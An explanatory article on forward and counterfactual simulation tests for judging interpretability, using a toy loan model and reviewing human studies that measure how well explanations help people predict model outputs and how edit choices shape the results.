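# Forward and counterfactual simulation tests of interpretability

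## What a simulation test is

A simulation test measures how well someone can predict what a machine-learning model will output. Researchers use such tests mostly to judge explanations of models, because they expect a good explanation to help a person predict what the model will do. There are two main kinds. In a forward test, the predictor sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In a counterfactual test, the predictor sees an input, the model's output for that input and an edited version of the input, and predicts the model's output for the edited version. Both tests come from interpretability research, the part of machine learning that tries to make models understandable to people, where researchers had long lacked an agreed way to tell whether a model was interpretable.

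### "You'll know it when you see it"

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that many papers asserted that a model was interpretable even though "interpretability" had "no formal technical meaning". He distinguished several possible meanings, including simulatability, which requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. By that standard, a model's type reveals little about how transparent it is. A linear model with a huge number of inputs, or a very deep decision tree (a flow chart of yes/no questions), could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

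A year later, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, described two ways researchers claimed interpretability without measuring it. Some showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that it must be interpretable somehow. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as linear models that use only a few inputs, and then searched for the best model in that class. Both approaches relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". Doshi-Velez and Kim saw some sense in this, because the models do look reasonable to people, and people are the right judges.

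We can't tell by intuition whether all the models in an "interpretable" class are equally interpretable, or how to rank a model that uses few features against one that relies on a few typical examples. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of decision trees. Hardly anyone would find a tree with 5,000 nodes as interpretable as a tree with five, but it is much less clear whether a designer should reduce the number of nodes or shorten the paths through the tree.

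### Defining a concept by how one measures it

An operational definition specifies a concept by the procedure used to measure it. For example, a psychologist may define fear as certain changes in heart rate, pupil size and the electrical activity of the skin, so that other laboratories can repeat the measurement and use the word in the same sense.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces the doctrine behind this practice to the physicist P. W. Bridgman, who argued in 1927 that a concept is nothing more than the set of operations used to measure it. His main example was length. We measure a table with a ruler, but we measure the distance to the Moon by timing light as it travels there and back. Bridgman held that these are strictly two concepts, because the operations differ, and that scientists may use one name for both only as long as the results agree wherever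 both procedures apply. Philosophers now regard the full doctrine as extreme, since a researcher can measure fear by heart rate without believing that fear is nothing more than heart rate. But Bridgman's warning about names is useful here, because "simulatability" now covers several procedures, and only experiments can show whether they agree.

Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". People could accept this definition and still disagree about which models are interpretable, so Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed deriving operational definitions from data. They imagined a large table in which each row is a real task, such as helping doctors to identify pneumonia patients, and each column is a method of explanation. Each cell records how well people did the task with that method. With enough data, statistical methods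 could identify the factors that make explanations useful, which might include how much time the user has or how many separate pieces an explanation contains. Because filling even one cell takes a study in a real application, they suggested that researchers first test their guesses about these factors in simpler experiments.

Their three levels of evaluation follow the same trade-off between realism and cost:

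- **Application-grounded evaluation** puts real users on the real task, for example doctors making diagnoses. An important baseline is how much explanations written by other people would have helped.
- **Human-grounded evaluation** keeps the people but simplifies the task, so that lay participants can replace experts who are expensive and hard to recruit.
- **Functionally-grounded evaluation** uses no people. The researcher picks a formal property, such as the number of features a model uses, and treats it as a proxy for interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once human experiments had already validated the proxy.

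Simulation tests are human-grounded evaluations. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of methods for explaining language-processing networks, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) give simulatability as another name for human-grounded evaluation and note that researchers in their area rarely attempt application-grounded evaluation. Because human-grounded tests use simplified tasks, predicting loan decisions well in a laboratory is evidence about real loan officers or applicants only as far as the simplified task keeps the essentials of the real one.

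The field has not settled on simulation as the standard measure of interpretability. Madsen and colleagues found no consensus on how to measure it, and *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) still lists this lack of consensus among the difficulties.

### The two tasks, with a toy loan model

In every simulation test, a predictor tries to predict the outputs of a subject model. The predictor is usually a human participant, though some recent studies use a language model. Most tests also give the predictor an explanation, meaning any account of the subject model's behaviour. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted the evaluation to work the same way whether the explanation was the model itself, open for inspection, or an account produced afterwards by another method.

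A toy subject model helps to keep these apart. It decides on loan applications from two facts, the applicant's income and whether the applicant has recently defaulted on a debt:

> Approve if and only if income is at least 40,000 **and** there is no recent default. Otherwise decline.

The predictor does not normally see this rule. Here is one item of each kind.

| | Forward item | Counterfactual item |
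|---|---|---|
| What the predictor sees | A new applicant: income 52,000, recent default | An applicant: income 35,000, no recent default. The model's output: decline. An edited version: income 45,000, no recent default |
| Question | What does the model output? | What does the model output for the edited version? |
| Correct prediction | Decline | Approve |

In the counterfactual item, the edit causes a flip, or change in the model's output. Raising the income only to 38,000 would leave the output at "decline", and a predictor who said so would be right.

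Now suppose the predictor receives the explanation "the model declines applicants who earn less than 40,000". This is true but incomplete, because it leaves out defaults. It leads to the correct answer on the counterfactual item, since the edit removes the only reason for declining that the predictor has been given. On the forward item, the omission will probably lead the predictor to say "approve". Whether an incomplete explanation looks good or bad therefore depends heavily on which items the experimenter picks.

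In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version of the forward task, the predictor gets an input and an explanation and has to say what the model will output, "regardless of the true output". The model may have been wrong to decline the applicant with an income of 52,000 and a recent default, who might have repaid the loan, but "decline" is still the correct prediction. A predictor who answers with their own view of who deserves a loan is doing a different task. To guard against this, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, told participants about a "robot" and instructed them to predict its answer instead of giving their own.

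### From finding an edit to predicting its effect

The counterfactual item in the table differs from Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 version, in which the predictor has to find the edit. People receive an explanation, an input and an output, and then say "what must be changed to change the method's prediction to a desired output". For the applicant who earns 35,000, the question would be what has to change for the model to approve, and a correct answer would be "an income of 40,000 or more".

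Hase and Bansal (2020) reversed the question in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, an experiment that compared people's predictions before and after they saw explanations. They supplied the edit and asked for the output, explaining that this is "more scalable than soliciting creative responses". If asked what must change in the toy model's input, one participant might propose an income of 40,000, another 90,000, and a third a guarantor, which is not an input the model has. The experimenter then has to run the model on each workable proposal and decide what to do with the rest. When the experimenter supplies the edits, all the participants can answer the same questions, and every answer is either "approve" or "decline".

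A person has to know roughly where the output changes to answer the 2017 question, but only has to judge a single case that somebody else chose to answer the 2020 question. With two possible outputs, even a blind guess at the 2020 question will often be right. The two questions are different procedures in Bridgman's sense, and a score on one cannot automatically be used in place of a score on the other.

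The 2017 paper's definition could include the newer question, since it ends with the words "and related variants". The idea of supplying the edit is also slightly older than 2020. Lage and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez and Kim, had participants work with hand-written rules about which meals or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so that nobody could use prior knowledge. In the counterfactual task, participants saw a recommendation and a change to one of the facts behind it, and said whether the alien's satisfaction with the recommendation would change.

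Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, came closer still. They asked 1,000 people to work out a small trained model's output for one input, then give its output for a slightly altered input without redoing the calculation on the page. The models were decision trees, logistic regressions (which turn a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability) and very small neural networks. Accuracy fell as the number of operations in the model rose. Hase and Bansal wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured counterfactual simulatability for machine-learning models. That looks too strong given this study, although Slack and colleagues showed people the models themselves, which is possible only when the models are tiny. Hase and Bansal tested explanations of networks too large for participants to work through by hand.

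Theirs is now the usual form. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) credits Hase and Bansal with the distinction between forward and counterfactual simulation and defines the counterfactual task as they did. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) gives the task in symbols, which come to this with slightly simplified notation:

> ŷ = P(x, y, e, x′)

Here x is the original input, y the subject model's output for it, e the explanation and x′ the edited input. P is the predictor, and its answer ŷ is correct if it matches the subject model's output for x′. For the loan item, x is the applicant with an income of 35,000, y is "decline" and x′ is the same applicant with an income of 45,000. When the subject model is a language model, the input is text and an edit can be as small as one word. In one pair from Hong and Roth's study, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" becomes "Could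 a cheetah outrun a sports car?"

The 2017 question is still sometimes used. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) describes a questionnaire about a model that labels short records of students' actions. Participants saw a record and its label, then chose from a list the addition or removal that would change the label. A fixed list avoids the problem of open-ended answers, so scalability alone may not be enough reason to drop the question. The basic wording of the forward task has changed less. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of the internal parts of neural networks), recommends showing people explanations of a model's components, asking them to predict its behaviour on new inputs, and comparing their accuracy with that of people who saw no explanation.

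### What counts as an explanation

Four kinds of explanation are common in these experiments. Feature weights measure how strongly each part of an input pushed the output one way or the other. The best-known method, LIME, computes them by sampling inputs close to the original and fitting a simple linear model to the subject model's outputs on those samples. Rules, which a method called Anchors produces, give a condition under which the subject model nearly always keeps the same output, such as "income below 40,000" for an applicant whom the loan model declines. Prototypes are typical examples, and the predictor sees the one most similar to the current input, such as an earlier applicant with an income of 33,000 whom the model also declined. A language model can also explain its own answer in text, either by reasoning step by step towards the answer or by justifying it afterwards, and Hong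 and Roth tested both.

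## Setting up a forward test

In a forward test, the experimenter chooses which inputs people learn from, which inputs they are tested on, whether they can see an explanation while predicting, whether they may abstain, and whether they may look back at the learning material. Published tests differ on all five choices, so "forward simulation accuracy" can measure rather different abilities in different experiments.

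### Inputs for learning and inputs for the test

Before the test, most experimenters show predictors examples of the subject model's inputs and outputs. For the toy loan model, these could be a dozen applicants with the model's decision on each. Some experimenters ask the predictor to guess each output before revealing it, so that the predictor practices with feedback.

Someone who studies enough applicants could work out both the income threshold and the rule about defaults without any explanation, so a high score after a session of explained examples doesn't show that the explanations helped. Researchers need to compare that score with the score of people who saw examples without explanations.

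The test inputs should be new to the predictor, who could otherwise answer from memory. Their mix also matters, because if the subject model is usually right, a predictor can do well by ignoring the model and giving the true answer. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) had participants predict the outputs of text classifiers on 20 texts from each of two datasets, chosen so that the classifiers were right 80% to 90% of the time. A participant who labelled every text correctly would have scored 80% to 90% without knowing anything about the classifiers.

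Many experimenters include far more of the model's mistakes than would occur naturally, so that people can't score well just by giving the true answer. If the model is wrong on half the test inputs and there are two possible outputs, a person who always gives the true answer scores 50%, the same as random guessing. However, the score then no longer estimates how often the person would predict the model correctly in ordinary use, where mistakes are rarer.

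### Reading an explanation or learning from it

The meaning of the score depends most on whether the predictor can see an explanation during the test. Suppose the test input is the applicant with an income of 52,000 and a recent default. In the shown design, the predictor gets this applicant and an explanation of the model's decision on them. In the withheld design, the predictor first studies explained decisions on other applicants, then gets this applicant with no explanation.

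Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward task uses the shown design, and *Rules or Weights?* (2026) still defines the task that way. *ConSim* (2025) defines the withheld design, dividing the experiment into an initial phase that describes the task, a learning phase with examples, outputs and optional explanations, and an evaluation phase with only new inputs.

The trouble with the shown design is leakage, where an explanation gives away the output that the predictor is supposed to work out. LIME makes this easy to see, because the parts of its linear model add up to a predicted probability. For the applicant above, a LIME explanation of the toy model could look like this:

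| Part of the explanation | Value |
|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.25 |
| Income of 40,000 or more | +0.50 |
| Recent default | −0.50 |
| Predicted probability of approval | 0.25 |

A linear fit produces these numbers if the four combinations of high or low income and default or no default are weighted equally. LIME gives more weight to samples close to the input, so its real output would differ somewhat. The last line is below one half, so the predictor correctly answers "decline". The last line is on the correct side of one half for all four kinds of applicant, so a predictor who reads only that line would score 100% without knowing what a default is.

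Deleting the last line wouldn't help much, because the predictor can add up the other three. Hase and Bansal argued that many explanation methods make the 2017 version of the task trivial, and pointed to LIME's predicted probability. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, imagine the extreme case of an explanation that encodes only the model's output. It would earn a perfect score in the shown design.

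When explanations are withheld at test time, people can't read the model's decision from them, since an explanation of one applicant's case doesn't contain the decision on the next. To do well, they have to learn a general rule from the explained examples, such as "a recent default leads to rejection whatever the income". This is hard with methods like LIME, which explain one output at a time. If people do badly, the explanations may be poor, or the experimenter may have shown too few of them or chosen unhelpful examples.

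### Two tests with the explanation in view

Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, ran the shown design on a large scale. The subject model was a small neural network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and newsgroup posts as about Christianity or atheism. Crowdworkers saw a text with 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed the network's output. They didn't study the network beforehand, but they were told in the instructions that it could be wrong. In total, 445 workers made 8,100 guesses on the reviews, and 406 workers made 7,200 on the posts.

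When the highlighted words were random, workers guessed correctly on 52% of the reviews. With words that explanation methods had picked as evidence for the network's output, accuracy rose to between 80% and 87%. Accuracy on the posts rose less, from 62% to between 74% and 79%.

The network's mistakes were especially revealing, because a worker who simply judges the text will guess the network's output wrong. Among positive reviews that the network had called negative, workers guessed the output correctly for 36% when ten random words were highlighted, and for 78% when the ten words were chosen by a method that deletes each word in turn and measures the effect. Nguyen also replaced some of the highlighted words with random ones, and accuracy fell as the share of random words grew.

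So the test does pick up differences in the quality of explanations, but it measures whether a worker can infer the output from the highlighted words. The methods chose those words because they supported the output, so highlighting "brilliant" and "terrific" in a review nearly gives away the answer. Workers never had to predict the output for a review without highlights. Even with highlights, they sometimes guessed wrong. In one post from the atheism newsgroup, the highlighted words included "thank", "seminary" and "question", which were more common in the Christianity newsgroup and had led the network to choose Christianity. Most people wouldn't know this, and the workers guessed atheism, which was the obvious answer from the text.

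Later in 2018, *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues) tried several test setups on the same neural network, which answers questions about photographs. Each of 280 crowdworkers got a single question, such as "Is it raining?", and 100 images, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. Some workers predicted whether the network would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer out of 1,000 possible ones.

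The explanations were heatmaps of the image regions that influenced the answer, or a bar chart of the network's confidence in its five most likely answers. The experimenters left the answers' names off the chart because the tallest bar would otherwise have revealed the output.

Practice with feedback raised workers' accuracy at predicting the network's exact answer from 21% to 51%. Always giving the network's most common answer to the question would have scored 31%. Among workers who predicted whether the network would be right, feedback raised accuracy from 63% to about 76%. Explanations made no statistically significant difference, whether workers saw them throughout, only in practice or only in the test.

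With only 280 workers split across two tasks and many arrangements, the study could have missed a modest benefit. There was also little reason to expect a benefit from the bar chart, which contained hardly any information to leak or learn from. A rule that predicted failure whenever the network's top confidence was low was right 60% of the time, compared with 58% for always predicting a correct answer.

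Hase and Bansal later criticised both studies for testing people on the same inputs that the explanations were about. This is true of Nguyen's test. But Chandrasekaran and colleagues already used a withheld design when they showed explanations only during practice.

### Permission to say "I don't know"

Neither study let people abstain. The case for abstention goes back to *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which held that interpretability depends on how often people think they can predict a model's behavior (coverage), how often those predictions are right (precision), and how much effort this takes.

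Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) ran a forward test in *Anchors* with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. Each student browsed ten outputs of a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then predicted the model's output for ten new people. They made ten more predictions after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing two. The explanations were either LIME weights or anchors, the rules that the Anchors method produces. Students were asked to predict only if they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Coverage was the share of cases in which they made a prediction, and precision was the share of those predictions that were right.

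| Explanations seen | Precision | Coverage | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 79.6% | 29.8 |
| One LIME explanation | 68.3% | 89.2% | 28.5 |
| One anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 13.0 |
| Two LIME explanations | 89.9% | 78.5% | 37.8 |
| Two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 10.5 |

A student with an anchor can check whether the rule applies to the new person and abstain if it doesn't. LIME weights don't show which cases they apply to, and students who had seen one LIME explanation answered more often and made more mistakes. The results were less consistent for a second model, which predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again. Students' precision after LIME was 98% with one explanation and 73% with two, but the study had few participants, so the difference may be noise.

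Precision can be perfect even when people can predict only a few cases. Multiplying precision by coverage gives roughly the share of all test cases that students predicted correctly. This share was 43% after one anchor, about the same as with no explanation (44%), and 61% after one LIME explanation. The anchor helped students reliably recognize when not to make a prediction. That is valuable if a wrong prediction is worse than a missing one, but of little use to someone who needs an answer in every case.

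Hase and Bansal made people predict every time because they thought that allowing abstention favours overly specific explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues had given an example of such an explanation. For one man whom the income model placed just above its decision threshold, the anchor needed nine conditions, including his age range, marital status, race, schooling and occupation. Almost nobody else would meet them all, so a predictor who had seen only this rule could abstain on nearly everyone and still achieve perfect precision.

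### Looking back at the examples

Experimenters who withhold explanations during the test must also decide what else predictors may look at. In the forward half of their before-and-after experiment, Hase and Bansal let people study 16 examples but not consult them while predicting. Some participants said they struggled to remember what they had learned. A low score in such a test could mean that people understood the explanations and then forgot them.

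Colin and colleagues therefore kept the latest training examples on the screen. They gathered data from 1,150 crowdworkers, excluded those who had misread the instructions or weren't paying attention, and analysed about 240 for each of three image tasks. Each person went through three rounds. In each round, they studied five images with the model's outputs, then predicted the outputs for seven new images without any explanation. Depending on the group, the five training images came with a heatmap from one of six explanation methods, no heatmap, or a heatmap unrelated to the model. The unrelated heatmap was included to check whether people simply pay more attention when there is something extra to look at.

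In the first task, the model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The model misclassified half of the images, so knowing about dogs didn't help people predict its outputs. In the second round, people who had trained without explanations predicted 66% of the outputs correctly, compared with 86% for people who had trained with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights broad regions of the image. Three of the six methods beat training without explanations by a statistically significant margin, and the unrelated heatmap did no better than no heatmap.

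The second task used leaves from two plant families that are hard for lay people to tell apart. Explanations helped again, but less. In the second round, accuracy was 77% without explanations and 89% with Saliency, the best method. Saliency had been among the least helpful methods in the husky task, so a method's success in one forward test is weak evidence that it will succeed in another.

In the third task, on two species of fox that the model often confused, none of the six methods helped. Colin and colleagues suggest that when two classes look alike, knowing where in the image the evidence lies isn't enough. For example, a heatmap over the ears doesn't show which ear shape the model treats as a sign of a red fox. Their evidence is a correlation across methods and tasks, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

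### Forward tests in 2026

Researchers still use the shown design alongside the withheld one, and some recent tests fall between the two. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict whether a simulated classifier would put a curve in class A or class B. The part of the curve that determined the class was highlighted. Participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback and 20 test predictions without it, and they saw the highlight throughout. This is strictly a shown design, but the highlight alone didn't indicate the class, so participants still had to learn during practice which pattern went with A and which with B.

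Because the experimenters had built the classifier, they could control how accurate the highlight was. For about a quarter of the participants, it matched the decisive stretch exactly, and for the others it overlapped by 85%, 70% or 55%. People predicted worse with 70% and 55% overlap than with an exact match, but no worse with 55% than with 70%. The comparison between 85% and an exact match was inconclusive. Even with exact highlights, only some participants predicted much better than chance. Some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used.

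*CoAX* (2026) uses both designs in one experiment. Its 335 participants practised on ten cases, predicting each one first without an explanation and then with one before getting feedback. Each then took 18 test trials with explanations and 18 without, in random order, and went through the whole procedure twice. A comparison group never saw explanations. This lets researchers tell how much of a person's success depends on having the explanation at hand and how much remains without it. The experimenters excluded another 165 people who failed questions about the instructions and the format of the explanations, so the scores describe only people who could follow the explanations.

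### A checklist

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to learn from | Examples with outputs: the score includes what people work out from the examples alone. | No examples: the score rests on the explanation and on what people already believe. |
| Test inputs | The natural mix: people can score well by giving the true answer if the model is usually right. | Half mistakes: giving the true answer is no better than guessing, but the score doesn't estimate accuracy in ordinary use. |
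| Explanation during the test | Shown: the score measures whether people can read the output from the explanation, and leakage can inflate it. | Withheld: the score measures whether people learned something that carries over to new inputs. |
| Abstention | Allowed: precision measures how far to trust people's confident predictions, and needs coverage beside it. | Not allowed: accuracy covers every input, lucky guesses included. |
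| Looking back | Allowed: the score measures how well people apply examples that they can still see. | Not allowed: the score also depends on memory. |

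## Setting up a counterfactual test

A counterfactual test involves most of the same choices as a forward test, but the experimenter also has to decide how to change the inputs. This decision can affect the results more than the explanations do. In one study, the same people, given no explanations, predicted a language model's answers with 82% accuracy for one kind of edit and 36% for another.

### From an original input to a test item

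The experimenter first picks the original inputs, and this choice limits which edits can change the output. For example, the toy loan model declines an applicant with an income of 35,000 and no default, but approves the same applicant if the income is raised by 5,000. If the applicant also has a recent default, changing the income alone will not change the output.

Next, the experimenter decides whether the predictor sees anything besides the original input and its output. Hase and Bansal also gave people the true label (for a loan, whether the applicant repaid), which showed them whether the model was right about the original input. Hong and Roth did not provide the true label, but their volunteers could often work it out because the inputs were general-knowledge questions.

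If the predictor gets an explanation, it should be an explanation of the model's output on the original input. The predictor already knows that output, so revealing it gives away nothing important. An explanation of the output on the edited input could leak the answer, as can happen in a forward test when the predictor sees explanations.

The experimenter then edits the input and runs the subject model on the edited version. Working out what the model ought to answer is not a safe substitute for running it. For one kind of edit, Hong and Roth had GPT-4 write hypothetical questions designed to reverse the original answer, but the subject models' answers changed for only 53% of them. A language model can also answer the same question differently on two runs, so even a well-informed prediction may be wrong.

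Finally, the experimenter must decide what share of the edits should flip the output. If 35% of them do, a predictor who always copies the original output scores 65%. If half of them do, copying scores 50%, the same as guessing between two outputs. The experimenter can reach the desired share by running the model on more edits than necessary and discarding some. After this selection, as in a forward test with extra model mistakes, the score no longer estimates accuracy in ordinary use.

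### People who make the edits themselves

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) ask people to find the edit themselves. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used a similar task but also let participants try out their edits and see the model's output.

The subject models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People get only about 60% of these reviews right, while both models got nearly 90%. Arora and colleagues chose the task because of this gap. They expected participants to have few preconceptions about fake reviews, and the models to rely on associations that people wouldn't guess. One model was a logistic regression on the words in the review. The other was BERT, a neural network trained on large amounts of general text and then adapted to the reviews.

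Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews so that they didn't have to remember everything until the end. For each review, they first guessed the model's output, which is a forward prediction. They then saw the output and the model's confidence, and had three minutes to edit the review to lower the confidence and, if possible, flip the output. The output and confidence updated as they typed. Most groups also saw highlighted words as an explanation on the training reviews, but not on the test reviews.

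Participants could not change the experience of the hotel that the guest described. They could shorten "My husband and I" to "We", but they couldn't add a complaint about the staff. Arora and colleagues discarded submissions that changed too much of the text and checked the rest by hand. Without these rules, a participant could have flipped the output by writing a different review.

The study had 173 participants, about 25 in each of seven groups. Some groups saw highlights from LIME or from integrated gradients, another method of computing feature weights. For two other groups, Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT, using BERT's outputs on about 13,700 additional hotel reviews, and it agreed with BERT on 88% of them. One of these two groups saw highlights based on the linear model's word weights. The other saw the same kind of highlights and lists of the 20 words that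 the linear model associated most strongly with each class.

| Subject model | Explanation during training | Correct guesses of the output | Test reviews flipped | Fall in confidence on test reviews (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 53.1% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
| Logistic regression | Its own word weights | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.9 |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
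| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| BERT | Imitation's word weights | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| BERT | Imitation's word weights and word lists | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

None of the explanations made people significantly better at guessing the output. But people who had seen the word lists flipped 32% of the test reviews, compared with 12% for people who had seen no explanation, a statistically significant difference. The evidence for word weights without the lists is weaker. Arora and colleagues describe the three-point gain for the logistic regression as significant at the 5% level, but their table of estimates marks it only at the 10% level. The gain from the imitation's weights is also significant only at the 10% level.

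The word lists helped people change BERT's output but not predict it. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few associations between words and outputs without understanding how all the words in a review combine. Similarly, someone who knows that a higher income helps a loan application knows what to change, but not whether an income of 38,000 is enough.

The editing scores also partly reflect trial and error, because people could still see the model's confidence while they edited the test reviews. They made 7.5 edits per review on average. The comparison between groups is fair, since everyone had this feedback, but a flipped prediction doesn't show that the person expected the flip. The task is also labor-intensive, since each participant spent 90 minutes on it and the researchers had to inspect the edits.

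### What makes an edit a bad test

Experimenters who supply the edits avoid these problems, but the results then depend on the quality of the edits. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, criticise earlier studies for using edits that are too small, too strange or too dependent on outside knowledge.

Most earlier methods change only one thing at a time, so they can't show whether an explanation captures how several facts work together. For the applicant with an income of 35,000 and a recent default, the toy model still declines if only the income rises or only the default disappears, but approves if both change. A person who answered "decline" to every single-change edit would get a perfect score without knowing anything about the rule.

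Other edits produce inputs that would rarely occur. Some researchers have inserted random words into a text, and others have let a language model rewrite it with few constraints. When Mayne and colleagues applied another team's editing method to the records of breast cancer patients, some of the edited records were medically inconsistent. A subject model may behave unusually on such inputs, so an explanation that is accurate for real patients could get a bad score.

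An edit can also depend on facts that the explanation never mentions. Mayne and colleagues take an example from Chen and colleagues' 2024 work on language models' explanations of their own answers. A model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and explains that the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. The edited question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A dollar bill weighs about a gram, so the answer should be yes, but the predictor has to know what the model believes about dollar bills, which the explanation doesn't include. A wrong prediction therefore isn't evidence against the explanation, and a correct one may come entirely from the predictor's own knowledge.

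An edit that avoids one of these faults can still have another. For example, changing several things at once makes it easier to test how they combine, but it also takes the edited input further from anything the explanation covers.

### Where the edits come from

The simplest method is to substitute words. Hong and Roth replaced a question's key term with a synonym or a broader term from WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning. They also used lists of words ordered by strength, such as "all", "most", "many" and "some", and replaced a word with a stronger or weaker one. Substitution takes little effort, is easy to repeat exactly, and keeps the edited question close to the original.

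The number of changed words is a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. Replacing "all" with "some" in "Do all birds fly?" reverses the correct answer, while replacing a word with a true synonym should change nothing. A program that swaps words from a list doesn't distinguish between these cases, so the experimenter has to run the subject model on the edited inputs to find out how hard a test they make.

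A language model can write more varied edits, including ones for inputs that have no obvious word to swap. Following Chen and colleagues, Hong and Roth gave language models a question and its answer, then asked for a follow-up question whose answer the models could confidently guess from the original answer. The instructions left out the explanation, so the explanation might not be relevant to the new question.

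The instructions can also push the model towards strange questions. In one of Hong and Roth's examples for GPT-4, the original question is whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan. The edit meant to reverse the answer raises the sea level by 4,000 metres. This clearly changes the answer, but users are unlikely to ask such a question.

For most of their test, Mayne and colleagues took counterfactual inputs from datasets of real people, such as patients or employees, instead of writing edits. They looked for records that differed from the original in at most two features. For a 45-year-old heart patient, the counterfactual could be another real patient who is 55 and has higher blood pressure. Such inputs are realistic, and they often change two features at once.

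The method needs a large table of comparable records, which doesn't exist for questions like whether a cheetah could outrun a car. Mayne and colleagues also converted numbers into ranges, such as an age between 40 and 50, so their items can't test whether an explanation places a threshold correctly within a range. They ensured that each set of similar records had a mix of true outcomes. This controls flips only indirectly, because a subject model can give two patients the same diagnosis even when only one is ill.

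In a separate experiment, Mayne and colleagues allowed the records to differ in up to one, three or five features. The predictors were language models, and the explanations helped them less as the limit rose. This is expected, since an explanation of one patient's diagnosis is less relevant to a less similar patient. An experimenter can therefore make the same explanations look more or less useful by choosing how much the records may differ.

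| Source of edits | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | Cheap, repeatable and close to the original | Many edits change nothing important |
| Language model | Works on almost any text and can aim for a flip | Odd inputs, or questions unrelated to the explanation |
| Similar real records | Realistic, and can change several features at once | Needs a large table of records, and can't create a change that the data lack |

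### Seven kinds of edit for the same 50 questions

Hong and Roth's human study is the most direct evidence of how much the kind of edit affects the result. They took 50 yes/no questions from StrategyQA, a collection of questions that require unstated facts, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", and prepared seven edited versions of each. GPT-4's answers to the edited versions were then predicted by 28 volunteers, who were university students and mostly frequent users of language models.

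The volunteers made one round of predictions without GPT-4's explanations and another with them. For each edited question, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5, predicted yes or no, and wrote a short reason. Volunteers who had no idea couldn't abstain. They had to choose the lowest confidence, guess, and write that they were guessing, so that researchers can separate guesses from real predictions without losing any answers.

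Three of the seven kinds of edit were questions written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. Hong and Roth designed the other four around the philosopher Paul Grice's ideas about how people cooperate in conversation, for example by giving as much information as the listener needs. Two of these were the word substitutions, the third added one or two relevant facts to the question, and the fourth was the hypothetical question designed to reverse the answer.

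| Kind of edit | Edits that flipped the output | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger or weaker word | 39.7% | 82% | 84% |
| Synonym or broader term | 40.1% | 76% | 80% |
| Added facts | 34.9% | 76% | 82% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 51.7% | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 49.7% | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 52.5% | 46% | 47% |
| Hypothetical that should reverse the answer | 53.4% | 36% | 40% |
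| All kinds | | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Overall, explanations raised accuracy by only two percentage points. The largest gain was six points, on questions edited by adding facts, and accuracy fell slightly on the questions written by GPT-3.5. Hong and Roth evaluated 100 questions for each kind of edit, so six points is about six answers. They acknowledge that their sample is too small to measure small effects well, so the evidence that explanations helped people is weak.

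Accuracy varied much more between kinds of edit, ranging from 36% to 82% without explanations. A researcher who used only word substitutions might have concluded that people can predict GPT-4 quite well, and one who used only the hypothetical questions, that they can't predict it at all.

Flip rates probably account for part of this. The three kinds of edit with the highest accuracy were also the three that flipped the output least often. Hong and Roth report that many volunteers predicted the same answer again when the edited question was close to the original, as their guidelines had suggested for similar questions. Copying the answer can't fully explain the volunteers' accuracy, because it would have scored between 60% and 65% on those three kinds and the volunteers did better. Hong and Roth calculated the flip rates separately from the human study, so the rates for the 50 selected questions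 may have been somewhat different.

The 36% accuracy on the hypothetical questions is harder to explain. Guessing should give about 50%, so either the volunteers shared a mistaken expectation about GPT-4 or the sample was unlucky.

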